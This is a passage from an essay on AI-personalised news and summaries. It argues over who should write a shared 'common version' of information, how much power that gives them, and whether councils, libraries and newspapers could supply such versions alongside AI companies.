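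The objection is weak against most of these remedies, because they place duties on companies and leave users free to ignore the result. Nadia would never have to open the standard version or follow a link. The objection is stronger against shared seeds, although a setting like Negroponte's personalisation knob could let her refuse those too. A fixed core is the only part she couldn't switch off, and it is easier to justify including a medicine warning in it than a film.

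The worry about power is harder to answer. Whoever writes the standard summary of the high street plan can decide whether it begins with safer shopping or lost parking, and with a billion users, even a slight slant would matter. Governments might also like to choose what everyone receives each day. But personalisation doesn't remove this power, because somebody still writes the instructions behind every private page. Fewer people can see the effect of those instructions, whereas opponents can at least quote a slanted page that everyone can open.

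Where an original exists, it should be the common version. The council is responsible for its own text, and residents can hold it to the wording. For everything else, it would be safer to have several common versions, from newspapers, broadcasters and libraries as well as AI companies, with a public record of changes to each. These institutions would have to compete for attention, and Sarkar doubts that people will trust an institution they have never had a shared experience with. A library that wants to supply a common version in ten years may need to reach its readers now, while they still have some habits in common.
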